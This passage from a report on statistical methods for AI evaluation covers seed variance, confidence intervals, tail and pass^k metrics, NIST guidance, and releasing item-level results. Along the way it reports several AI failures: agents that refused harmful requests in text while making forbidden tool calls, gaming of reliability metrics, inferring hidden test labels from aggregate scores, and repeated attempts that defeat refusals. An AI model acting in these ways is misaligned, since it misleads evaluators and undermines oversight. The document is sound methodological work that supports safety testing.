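Similarly, when one training run scores higher than another that differs only in its seed, its model may be better, or it may just happen to suit the test questions. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

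Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so most of their advantage came from luck on a limited set of images.

The explanation is that the runs made nearly independent errors. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 22.0% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.8%. Test accuracy thus behaves like the average of 10,000 coin flips, each with its own bias. If run $h$ gets image $i$ wrong with probability $\varepsilon_i$, the genuine variance between runs is approximately

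$$\operatorname{Var}_h(\text{test accuracy}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

The coin flips alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root leaves a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points that chance doesn't explain.

Jordan found two exceptions. The genuine standard deviation was about 2 points when fine-tuning was unstable, as with BERT-large, an early language model. It was also larger on test images unlike the training data. For classifiers trained on photographs, it was 0.03 points on similar photographs and 0.26 on sketches.

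Later work on language models has found large, real differences between seeds, especially on unfamiliar data. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition language model with six seeds. The models' word error rates differed by only 0.04 points on recordings like the training data, but by 8.57 points on another collection. They also measured the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served accent groups. To check whether a small test set explained the differences between seeds, they enlarged their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The uncertainty due to the choice of recordings became nine times smaller, but the ratio's standard deviation between seeds hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. The ratio closely followed overall accuracy, so this result is better evidence of unstable accuracy than of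 unstable fairness.

Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern for safety when they compared average failure rates for models trained on 25 sets of pretraining data. A single model's failure rate estimated its dataset's average with a standard error of 3.4 points, although sampling noise could account for only about 0.2 points of that. The dataset averages varied about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Comparing two datasets using one model from each put them in the wrong order 23% of the time.

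The answer depends on the task. Wang compared training seeds on two benchmarks and found more significant differences than chance would produce on one, but fewer on the other. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), variation between seeds was about as large as the uncertainty from the test set. Jordan's main result may not apply to safety tests, because they often use inputs unlike ordinary training data.

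### When the mean is the right target

Real differences between examples don't necessarily make the mean a bad measure. What matters is how failures turn into harm. Suppose 1,000 people each use a model 100 times. Model A fails in 1% of uses for everyone, while model B fails in 20% of uses for 50 people and never for the others. Both have an average failure rate of 1%, but their expected harm depends on what a failure does:

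| How harm occurs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure does the same small harm | 1,000 small harms | 1,000 small harms |
| One failure is enough to harm a person seriously | 634 people harmed | 50 people harmed |
| A person can cope with up to nine failures | Almost nobody harmed | 50 people harmed |

If harm is additive, as in the first row, the mean is enough to predict the total. If there is a threshold, the distribution matters too, and concentrated failures can be better or worse than evenly spread ones.

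The mean is also a natural way to choose one policy for a whole population. The intervention from the start of this report had an effect of +2 on 60 inputs and −1 on 40. If gains and losses matter equally and developers must use it on every input or none, its mean effect of +0.8 is a good reason to use it. If they could identify the 40 inputs with negative effects in advance and switch it off there, the mean would rise to +1.2.

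Acting on false reversals reduces an intervention's benefit. Suppose the intervention has a true effect of +0.5 on every example, but developers switch it off for the 31% of examples where a single noisy measurement makes the effect look reversed. The mean effect then falls from 0.50 to about 0.35.

Averages work well for tracking a model over time if testers use enough examples and don't change them or the scoring. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across repeated runs of the same model, and the problem is worst on tests of only 30 or 40 questions.

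Testers must also decide which average they want. NIST distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. When testers track progress on a fixed set, only the noise in the answers matters. Claims about the wider population need larger error bars, so two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without strong evidence that they would differ on other similar questions.

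### When one failure matters more than the mean

If an agent deletes a company's only copy of its data, a thousand well-handled tasks don't make up for it. Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to draft US guidance on testing, calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and proposes measures from safety-critical engineering.

A promise to each user also requires more than a good average. Suppose a company wants every user to have at least a 99% chance of getting through 100 uses without a failure. Each user's failure rate must then be no higher than about 1 in 10,000. The average could be 1 in 10,000 even if one user in 100 had a failure rate of 1%, and that user would have only a 37% chance of getting through 100 uses without a failure.

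When an adversary chooses the input, the highest compliance rates on individual prompts matter more than the average. Larsen looked at 454 combinations of model and prompt that produced at least one fully compliant response in 20 samples. For these, an attacker would need a median of two attempts to get one. So although the models refused most requests, many of these prompts were real weak spots that worked about half the time or more.

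Wang gives an example from problem-solving in which the model with the lower mean does better when allowed repeated attempts. One model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher mean, 50% against 10%. But if a reliable checker can recognise a correct answer, the first model will eventually solve every problem. An attacker who can recognise a useful harmful answer benefits from repeated attempts in the same way.

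Noise explains an apparent reversal more easily than a harmful output. It can make an intervention seem to backfire on an example where its true effect is positive. But if a model gives dangerous instructions even once, and the judge has labelled the response correctly, the model's true rate of harmful responses to that prompt is above zero. More samples can only improve the estimate of that rate.

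## Which statistics should be reported beside the mean?

Every mean should come with its standard error, the number of items, and the number of independent groups those items belong to. A plot of the per-example effects shows most of what the mean hides, without any extra runs. Other statistics, such as the average over the worst cases or the share of requests that a model refuses every time, suit particular purposes. All of them can mislead, and having many to choose from makes it easier to pick a flattering one.

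### A small dataset

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests more often. Testers send it twelve requests, three on each of four topics, ten times before the training and ten times after:

| Topic | Refusals in ten, before | Refusals in ten, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5, 6, 4 | 9, 10, 9 | +4, +4, +5 |
| Hacking | 6, 5, 7 | 10, 9, 10 | +4, +4, +3 |
| Weapons | 8, 7, 9 | 10, 10, 10 | +2, +3, +1 |
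| Harassment | 8, 7, 9 | 5, 6, 6 | −3, −1, −3 |

The refusal rate rises from 67.5% (81 of 120) to 86.7% (104 of 120), so the mean effect is +19.2 percentage points.

### Plotting the effects

The simplest addition is a chart with one dot per request, sorted by effect size or grouped by topic. Unlike any single number, a chart grouped by topic would show both that the effect here is above zero for nine requests and below zero for three, and that those three are all about harassment.

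Each dot includes sampling noise, so the dots are more spread out than the true effects. Error bars help when the plot shows a dozen requests but become unreadable when it shows thousands. A histogram is clearer then, although very wide bins can merge two clusters into one.

### The fraction reversed

Three of the twelve effects are negative, so the fraction reversed is 25%. This fraction needs a confidence interval beside it because, with only twelve requests, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 53%.

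Sampling noise can inflate this fraction. Across the harassment requests combined, refusals fell from 24 in 30 to 17 in 30, which is only borderline evidence of a real reversal. The fraction also counts a 10-point drop the same as a 30-point drop.

### Quantiles and the mean of the worst cases

The median effect here is +30 points, well above the mean. It would still be +30 if the model had stopped refusing harassment requests altogether, so testers worried about bad cases should also report a low quantile, such as the 25th percentile, below which a quarter of the results fall. With only twelve requests, though, the 25th percentile is −5, 0 or +5 points, depending on which common formula is used.

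Quantiles can also change abruptly. In the earlier made-up audit of model B, 44 of 1,000 transcripts scored 10, the worst possible score, and the rest scored 1, so the 95th percentile is 1 and the 96th is 10.

A tail mean, which finance calls expected shortfall, avoids this jump by averaging all the cases in the worst share. With the results sorted from worst to best and $m$ of them in that share,

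$$\text{tail mean} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} x_{(j)}.$$

For model B, the worst 5% of transcripts average 8.9. In the refusal data, the worst quarter consists of three requests with a mean effect of −23 points.

Noise lowers a tail mean, because the worst cases are partly the result of bad luck. Even if the training had added 19 points on every request, the worst quarter would average about −2 points in a test this small. Testers can remove this bias by splitting the samples in half, as Chang and colleagues did with jailbreak prompts. They should also report how many cases the tail contains, since a mean of three requests is very imprecise.

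### Every time, or at least once

With repeated samples, testers can ask how often a model succeeds on all of $k$ attempts, often written pass^k, or on at least one, written pass@k. If a model succeeded $c$ times in $n$ samples of an item, the estimated chance that it succeeds on all of $k$ attempts is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The estimate for at least one success is the same as for repeated attacks.

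The model refused all five attempts on 14.6% of requests before training and 62.9% after. It refused at least one of the five on more than 99% of requests both before and after, so that figure is almost useless for judging safety. Someone who asks five times gets a harmful answer unless the model refuses every time, so the attack success rate for five attempts is 100% minus the percentage of requests it refused all five times, or 37.1% after training.

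If a user can run each program a coding model writes and keep one that works, the useful measure may be whether at least one attempt succeeds. An agent that acts without supervision needs to succeed every time.

Both figures are hard to interpret without $k$, the number of attempts at each request. The two models at the start of this report each complied with 10% of harmful requests, one at random and the other always on the same ten in a hundred. The first refuses all five attempts on 59% of requests and all ten on 35%, while the second refuses every attempt on 90% of requests for any $k$.

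### Ratios with both of their parts

If every answer that wasn't a refusal was harmful, the training cut harmful answers from 39 to 16, a reduction of 59%. This ratio is easy to understand but varies widely by topic. It is 100% for weapons, where harmful answers fell from 6 to 0, and −117% for harassment, where they rose from 6 to 13. The four topic ratios average 40%.

Anyone who publishes such a ratio should also give the numerator and denominator, so that readers can see how small the starting numbers were and pool the results themselves. Likewise, performance gap recovered should be reported with the scores of the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling.

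### Three standard errors for one mean

How precise is the mean effect of +19.2 points? The answer depends on what it is supposed to describe:

| The claim covers | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only these twelve requests | 5.1 points | 9 to 29 |
| Other requests like them, treating all requests as independent | 8.1 points | 3 to 35 |
| Other requests like them, allowing for similarity within topics | 13.2 points | −7 to 45 |

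The first row accounts only for randomness in the model's answers. The other two rows also account for the choice of requests, because a different set of twelve might have included more requests on which the training backfires.

The last row allows for clustering, which means that items in the same group tend to have similar results. Miller recommends a correction that social scientists often use. With $d_i$ for the difference between the score on item $i$ and the mean score,

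$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{clusters } c}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in c} d_i\Big)^2 - \sum_{i \in c} d_i^2\Big].$$

The added term is large when items in the same cluster are all above the mean or all below it, as they are for harassment. If every item in a cluster had the same result, the cluster would count as one observation. In the example, the correction makes the evidence for an average improvement inconclusive. Even the corrected error is probably too small, because four topics are too few to estimate how much topics differ.

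Real tests can need a large correction for clustering too. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correction raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on maths problems translated into several languages, but barely changed it on another reading test. Safety tests often contain clusters as well, such as paraphrases of one request or variations on one scenario.

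### Comparing results item by item

When two models answer the same items, testers should calculate the difference in their scores on each item and then the standard error of those differences. This paired comparison usually gives a smaller standard error, because some items are hard for both models. In Miller's illustration, a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

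The refusal data are an exception, because pairing increases the standard error instead of reducing it. Requests that the model often refused before training tended to have lower refusal rates afterwards (a correlation of −0.30), so the paired standard error is 8.1 points, compared with 7.1 if the two sets of results are treated as unrelated. The paired figure is still the right one to report.

Miller suggests publishing the difference in mean score for each pair of models, along with its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. Other researchers can't calculate that standard error from the two means and their standard errors alone.

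### When there are too few items for a bell curve

The usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Miller's formulas use this approximation, which can fail on small tests.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one of 50 requests. The usual 95% confidence interval for its failure rate, based on a normal approximation, runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, though a rate can't be negative. If the model gives no harmful answers, the interval has zero width, as if the test had proved the model perfectly safe. The approximation is worst near 0% and 100%, where good safety scores lie.

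Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions each. They knew the true success rates, so they could count how often each kind of interval contained them. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times, also did badly.

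Two methods came close to the intended 95%. One is the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For one failure in 50, the interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5%. The other method, which is Bayesian, starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely and updates this with the data. After $c$ successes in $n$ trials, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1+c$ and $1+n-c$, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

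These are the results for the three reversals in twelve requests:

| Method | 95% interval for the fraction reversed |
|---|---|
| Usual approximation | 0.5% to 49.5% |
| Wilson | 9% to 53% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first | 9% to 54% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 5% to 57% |

The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals tend to be wider than necessary. All four methods treat the requests as independent, so none of them accounts for clustering. In simulations with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every test size.

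The Bayesian approach also works for ratios, which aren't simple averages. An analyst draws many plausible values for the numerator and denominator, calculates the ratio each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Bowyer and colleagues note that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models left out confidence intervals for measures that weren't simple averages.

Bowyer and colleagues' main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because they draw the true success rates from the same distribution that the method assumes. With other distributions, the method still generally did at least as well as the usual approximation. Bowyer and colleagues also disagree with Miller less than it seems. They accept the usual intervals for tests with thousands of items, and Miller estimates that a new test should have about 1,000 questions to detect a difference of three points.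 But many safety tests are much smaller, and so are the subgroups within large tests.

### These items, or items like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) gives names to the two kinds of claim in the table of standard errors. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar items that could have been in it.

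Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which medicine and the social sciences already use widely. A simple version for several AI models and many items is

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = a_m - b_i, \qquad b_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $p_{mi}$ is the chance that model $m$ gets item $i$ right, $a_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. The abilities are separate numbers to estimate, while the difficulties come from a shared bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The name "mixed" refers to this combination. Fitting all the results together gives each model's expected accuracy on new items, the difficulty of every item, and the shares of the variance that lie between and within items.

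NIST tested a method for estimating accuracy on 22 language models and three benchmarks, which covered advanced science questions, reasoning tasks and general knowledge in many languages. It reported that the estimates of generalized accuracy were close to plain averages but had narrower confidence intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the standard formula gave intervals that were too wide, because it treats the questions as a random sample when they are fixed.

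The difficulty estimates showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the models. The question writers' own difficulty ratings did little to predict which questions were hard for the models. A question with a surprising estimate may have a mistake in its answer key, so testers can use the estimates to decide which questions to check.

The narrower intervals depend on the statistical model's assumptions. The simple version above assumes that the same items are hard for every AI model. A safety failure specific to one AI model would break that assumption, so analysts would need to add a term for combinations of AI model and item. NIST says mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions. The three benchmarks all measure ability, so the NIST report doesn't show how well the method works on rare safety failures.

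### What NIST's draft guidance asks for

AI 800-2, a separate NIST document, gives voluntary, practical guidance on running automated tests and has a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST announced the first public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that, under NIST's draft, testers should give confidence intervals or standard errors, limit their claims to what the benchmark covers, and consider publishing item-level results beside the aggregate ones. The draft describes releasing transcripts and measuring worst-case behaviour as emerging practices.

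In their comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton University asked for reports to also include worst-case outcomes, the distribution of failures by severity, and the variance between repeated runs of each task. They wanted a warning, too, that a single run doesn't establish reliable ability.

NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026. In July, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the first draft. The final version might appear under a new number, because in November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced a draft on a related subject numbered in a different series, as SP 2400-801.

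### Twelve measures of reliability

The Princeton comments draw on the work of Rabanser and colleagues, whose safety score appeared at the start of this report. They propose twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures capture |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the outcome, the types of action, their order and the resources used stay the same across repeated runs |
| Robustness | How much success falls when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
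| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures (three measures) |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

They measure consistency of outcome over $T$ tasks as

$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t),$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For the twelve harmful requests, consistency rises from 0.22 to 0.67 with training. But a model that always complied with every request would score a perfect 1, so this measure is useful only beside the success rate.

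With few runs, chance also raises the score. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on a task should score 0, but with five runs its expected score is 0.2. Each robustness measure is a ratio of two average success rates, so it misses changes that cancel out. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail, its robustness would still be a perfect 1.

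The March 2026 Princeton comments describe over 500 benchmark runs on 14 models. The latest version of the study covers 15 models and corrects a mistake in how an earlier version calculated outcome consistency. Its tasks come from a general assistant benchmark and a simulated customer service desk.

Over two years of model releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability, which rose moderately on customer service and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

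The customer service results come from only 26 of the original 50 tasks, because the other 24 had errors. Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability for almost every agent. An agent that confidently solves a task will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong, so benchmark errors can distort these measures as well as the mean. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one program to run the agents on each benchmark, and they acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective.

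### Do these statistics change conclusions?

A significant difference in benchmark accuracy may not be significant in generalized accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that a more accurate agent isn't necessarily more consistent. In Gadgil and colleagues' steering experiments, one method's mean effect on safety questions turned positive, although the method still moved 53% of examples the wrong way.

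These studies address what researchers can conclude from data, but none tested whether developers who saw the extra statistics made different decisions about releasing a model. When two models' scores are far apart on a large test, a better interval is also unlikely to change which model looks safer.

Testers who have kept their item-level results can plot the effects, calculate quantiles and tail means, and correct for clusters without extra runs. They need repeated samples to calculate all-of-$k$ scores and to separate noise from real differences. The Princeton tests averaged about 36 benchmark runs per model, or about 18 on each benchmark if the runs were split evenly.

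Adding questions can be a better use of the budget than taking more samples per question. Miller gives an example with 198 questions, where taking ten samples per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, about 610 questions with one sample each would detect the same difference with less than a third as many answers. But writing about 400 good new questions may cost more than running the model, and a single sample per question can't show which questions the model answers inconsistently.

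### Choosing for a purpose

Most reports need only a few of these statistics. Which ones depends on the decision:

| Purpose | What to report beside the mean |
|---|---|
| Estimating total harm when small harms add up | Standard error, with the numbers of items and clusters |
| Deciding whether to apply a method to every input | Plot of effects, and the fraction reversed with its interval |
| Limiting severe failures | Tail mean, with the number of cases in it, and the worst-group score |
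| Judging resistance to repeated requests | Share of requests refused on all $k$ attempts, with $k$ |
| Comparing two models on the same items | Mean paired difference and its standard error |
| Comparing improvements from different starting points | Ratio, with its numerator and denominator |
| Predicting results on new items | Generalized accuracy, with the variance between and within items |

A longer list of acceptable statistics gives researchers more freedom to choose a flattering one. The developer in the example could accurately advertise a median improvement of 30 points, a fourfold rise in requests refused five times out of five, or a 59% cut in harmful answers. A critic could reply, just as accurately, that the worst quarter of requests got 23 points worse.

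Researchers can limit this freedom by choosing the statistics, the value of $k$, the size of the tail and the definition of a cluster before they see the results. They should then report the same set of statistics for every model, whether or not the results look good. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could also train agents to score well on reliability measures without fixing the underlying faults. A fixed list doesn't prevent that, so testers still need new tasks and monitoring after release.

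## What does publishing the result of every test item make possible?

If testers publish the input, output and score for every item, other people can compare models item by item, look for faulty questions, and rescore old outputs under a new rule. They can't do any of this with only an average. The main objections are that published items may end up in training data and that some records contain dangerous or private material. Partial releases can avoid much of the risk, but the available counts suggest that item-level releases of any kind are rare.

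### What a record holds

An item-level record describes one test item and what happened when a model answered it. In April 2026, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduced OpenEval, a public archive of such records. Each one contains:

1. the original item, with any reference answer
2. the exact prompt the model received, which may add instructions or worked examples
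3. the model and its settings
4. the response
5. one or more scores, and how the testers calculated them

Nobody can work out the result of each item from the mean alone. If a model passes 90 of 100 items, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten failures.

Per-item results also help readers judge whether a difference between two models is due to chance. Suppose two models fail 20 and 30 of the same 200 requests, a difference of 5 percentage points. If the first model's failures are all among the second's, the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points. If the models have no failures in common, it is about 3.5 points. The averages are the same in both cases, but the difference is convincing in the first and could easily be due to chance in the second.

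Researchers can't always run a test again, because companies withdraw old models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that 10 of the 15 models it names were no longer available by August 2026. The study also rechecked seven of its own claims and assumptions. Only one was still strongly supported, and the stored data were enough to expose every failure.

### From a proposal to an archive

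In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues called on researchers to publish every system's result on every test item. They gave the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They also asked researchers to label the features of each item, so that others could break down the results in new ways.

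Stanford's HELM project released results for individual test items across a range of models. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) later published every prompt and prediction for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. OpenEval converts results like these into a common format and holds over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items.

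### Faulty items

OpenEval's creators used the archive to look for bad questions. For each item, they calculated its discrimination, which is the correlation across models between the score on that item and the total score on all the others:

$$r_i = \operatorname{Corr}_m\Big(y_{mi},\ \sum_{j \neq i} y_{mj}\Big),$$

where $y_{mi}$ is model $m$'s score on item $i$. On a good item, models that do well on the rest of the test usually do well here too. A value near zero or below may mean that the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. In a refusal test, it might point to a harmless request that someone had labelled as harmful.

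In results from 66 models on 567 MMLU questions, one question had a discrimination of 0.84, while others were near zero or negative. MMLU-Pro, a harder, expert-reviewed version, had a smaller share of weak questions. Many of its questions were also very easy for the 72 newer models in the sample.

Low discrimination is a reason to read a question, but it isn't enough reason to delete it. The question may test a skill that the rest of the test barely covers, and models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. The MMLU-Pro estimates barely changed when the researchers left out each developer's models in turn, so the estimates don't seem to depend on any one company's models.

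### Items that measure something else

The archive also helped show that a test may not measure what its name suggests. One part of bAbI, an older reasoning benchmark, tests simple deduction. An item might state that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then ask what Emily fears.

OpenEval grouped the items by which models got them right and wrong. With nine exceptions, the items formed three clusters that matched their answers, one for "sheep", one for "wolf", and one for "mouse" or "cat". Success therefore seems to depend partly on a model's tendency to name certain animals. A model might choose "wolf" because people commonly fear wolves, without making the deduction.

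A safety test could have the same fault as these tests of ability. If a model refuses requests because they contain alarming words, its results may cluster by vocabulary instead of by how harmful the requests are.

### One model, one benchmark, two scores

Even a correct average is hard to use if the reader doesn't know the test conditions. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format and a shared archive for results from papers, leaderboards and test programs. The format records who produced a result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. An optional second file holds the prompts, outputs and scores for individual items.

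LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, scored 63.7% on MMLU with the test program HELM and 48.8% with one from the research group EleutherAI. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to small differences in the prompts and a larger difference in the scoring. HELM had the model write the letter of its answer, while EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each option.

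The choice of program also changed which model looked better:

| Model | HELM | EleutherAI's program |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6% | 33.3% |

EleutherAI's program was later updated to match the original scoring method.

Item-level records can help explain why a rerun gives a different score from the published one. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM tests and compared each score with the published one. On one reasoning test, a Pythia model's published answers were all empty and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low but non-zero scores. On another test, the two runs used different questions despite following the same recipe. Neither explanation could have been found from the average scores alone.

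### Scoring old runs again

Stored runs are especially useful when testers discover a mistake in the scoring. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, November 2026) audits VLA-Arena, a leaderboard for AI models that control simulated robots. The leaderboard gives each model a success rate and an average safety cost, which rises when the robot touches obstacles or knocks things over. The scoring program changed in July 2026.

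The old program often compared an object's position with the wrong starting position. When Jiang kept the robot still, the program recorded teapots as fallen in 87% of checks. It also penalized falls only if the robot completed its task, so a model that succeeded more often accumulated more false penalties.

Jiang recorded 500 runs of one model, $\pi_0$, and 600 of another, SmolVLA, on the same five tasks and scored them under both rules:

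| | $\pi_0$ | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 89% | 36% |
| **Old rule:** cost per successful run | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Cost per failed run | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Average cost | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| **New rule:** cost per successful run | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Cost per failed run | 7.0 | 23.7 |
| Average cost | 1.1 | 15.3 |

Under the old rule, SmolVLA looked safer on average, even though its cost was higher in successful runs and slightly higher in failed ones. This is a case of Simpson's paradox. SmolVLA had the lower average because it usually failed, and failed runs had almost no cost. The gap between the models nearly disappears when falls are not counted in the cost.

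The new rule reverses the ranking, but its cost is tied to failure instead. Almost all of SmolVLA's extra cost comes from runs where it failed the task. Some of this cost reflects real disturbance, since obstacles moved or tilted noticeably in 79% of the SmolVLA runs where only the new rule counted contact as a cost. Jiang still doesn't treat either ranking as a valid measure of safety.

Jiang could make this comparison only for newly recorded runs, because the published leaderboard entries came without logs. Jiang inferred from patterns in their averages that 26 of the 30 entries were compatible with the old program. Under the assumptions of Jiang's model, correcting for the false charges would reverse the order of at least six pairs of entries on the tasks in the table, with a best estimate of 93 pairs. With logs of each run, Jiang could have calculated the number directly.

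Jiang replayed the recorded actions from the same starting positions and accepted a replay only if it matched the original exactly. A list of final scores would not have been enough to do this.

### Asking a question the first testers didn't ask

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) reanalysed published records from a test of AI agents. The records included 4,855 responses whose text a grader had judged safe. In 1,002 of them, or about 21%, the agent had also made a forbidden tool call. Nearly all of those 1,002 responses refused the harmful request in writing. Masters and colleagues found this without rerunning any model, because the published records included the tool calls as well as the text.

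Stored outputs also let researchers score the same answers under different published rules. One set of entries to machine-learning competitions had a pass rate of 34.2% if passing meant beating the median competitor, and 13.3% if it meant winning a gold medal. On a test of tool use, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On two simpler tests, changing how the program ran or read the answers moved scores by only about one point, so such changes seem to affect agents' scores more.

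### Objections to release

The most common objection is that publication risks contamination. If test questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will be too high. OpenEval's creators reply that a public list also helps developers remove test items from their training data, and that item-level results help outsiders look for signs of contamination. They suggest keeping some items secret, releasing others after a delay, or limiting access to registered researchers. They acknowledge that nobody has shown how well these safeguards would work in practice.

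Developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED) for the international evaluation network. ISED concludes that testers must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce contamination substantially.

Detailed results could also make it easier to tune a model to a test, because they show which items the model fails. Publishing only averages doesn't fully prevent this, since Anthropic's automated researchers worked out some correct labels from the overall score alone. New test items offer better protection, but testers have to make sure the new items are as difficult as the old ones.

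Safety tests raise a more serious problem because publishing their records can be dangerous. A test about weapons may contain instructions for making them, and a log of successful jailbreaks shows people how to bypass the model's safeguards. ISED advises testers to withhold such material from the public and instead describe how they built and checked the test, perhaps with harmless synthetic examples. Governments and the model's developer could receive more detail under suitable controls.

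Privacy is another limit, especially for tests like OpenAI's Deployment Simulation that use real conversations. Removing names may not protect someone who has described an unusual illness or a dispute at work. Burnell and colleagues accept that privacy will sometimes prevent release, but expect those cases to be exceptions.

The last objection is that publishing every result takes work. Testers have already paid for the model's responses, but they still need to convert, check, upload and store them. Burnell and colleagues add that researchers get little credit for this and may fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish a discovery first. But converting the files once is much cheaper than having every research group repeat the tests. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that reproducing the results in their archive would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

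### What a partial release allows

Testers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing only a mean:

| Release | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scores with item numbers and group labels, but no text | Paired comparisons, plots of effects, tail means, corrections for clusters | Checking the judge or the wording of an item |
| Redacted text and scores | Some checks of the judge's decisions | Any check that depends on the removed passages |
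| Full records for approved researchers | Re-scoring and searches for new kinds of failure | Checks by the general public |
| Full records for some items, with the rest held back | Public analysis of the released items, and a comparison with secret ones | Public checks of the secret items |

Readers can compare models item by item from scores alone only if testers use the same item numbers for every model. But if the prompts are public and the numbers show which prompt each score belongs to, an attacker can use even a plain list of scores to choose which prompts to try first. Random item numbers would reduce that risk.

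Masters and colleagues propose that every release include a list of what the testers removed and why, along with a note on whether the release is complete, redacted, restricted or only a description. Readers could then tell whether a failure is absent because it never happened or because the testers removed it.

### How many testers release their data?

Nobody appears to have counted how many safety papers or system cards publish item-level results. Several studies have counted related things:

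| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, citing a 2018 analysis | Papers at leading AI conferences that fully reported their results | 4% |
| *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) | Sources on compressed models that released matching item-level outputs | 0 of 16 |
| Masters and colleagues | Popular code repositories that report failed or skipped runs beside the main score | 0 of 50 |
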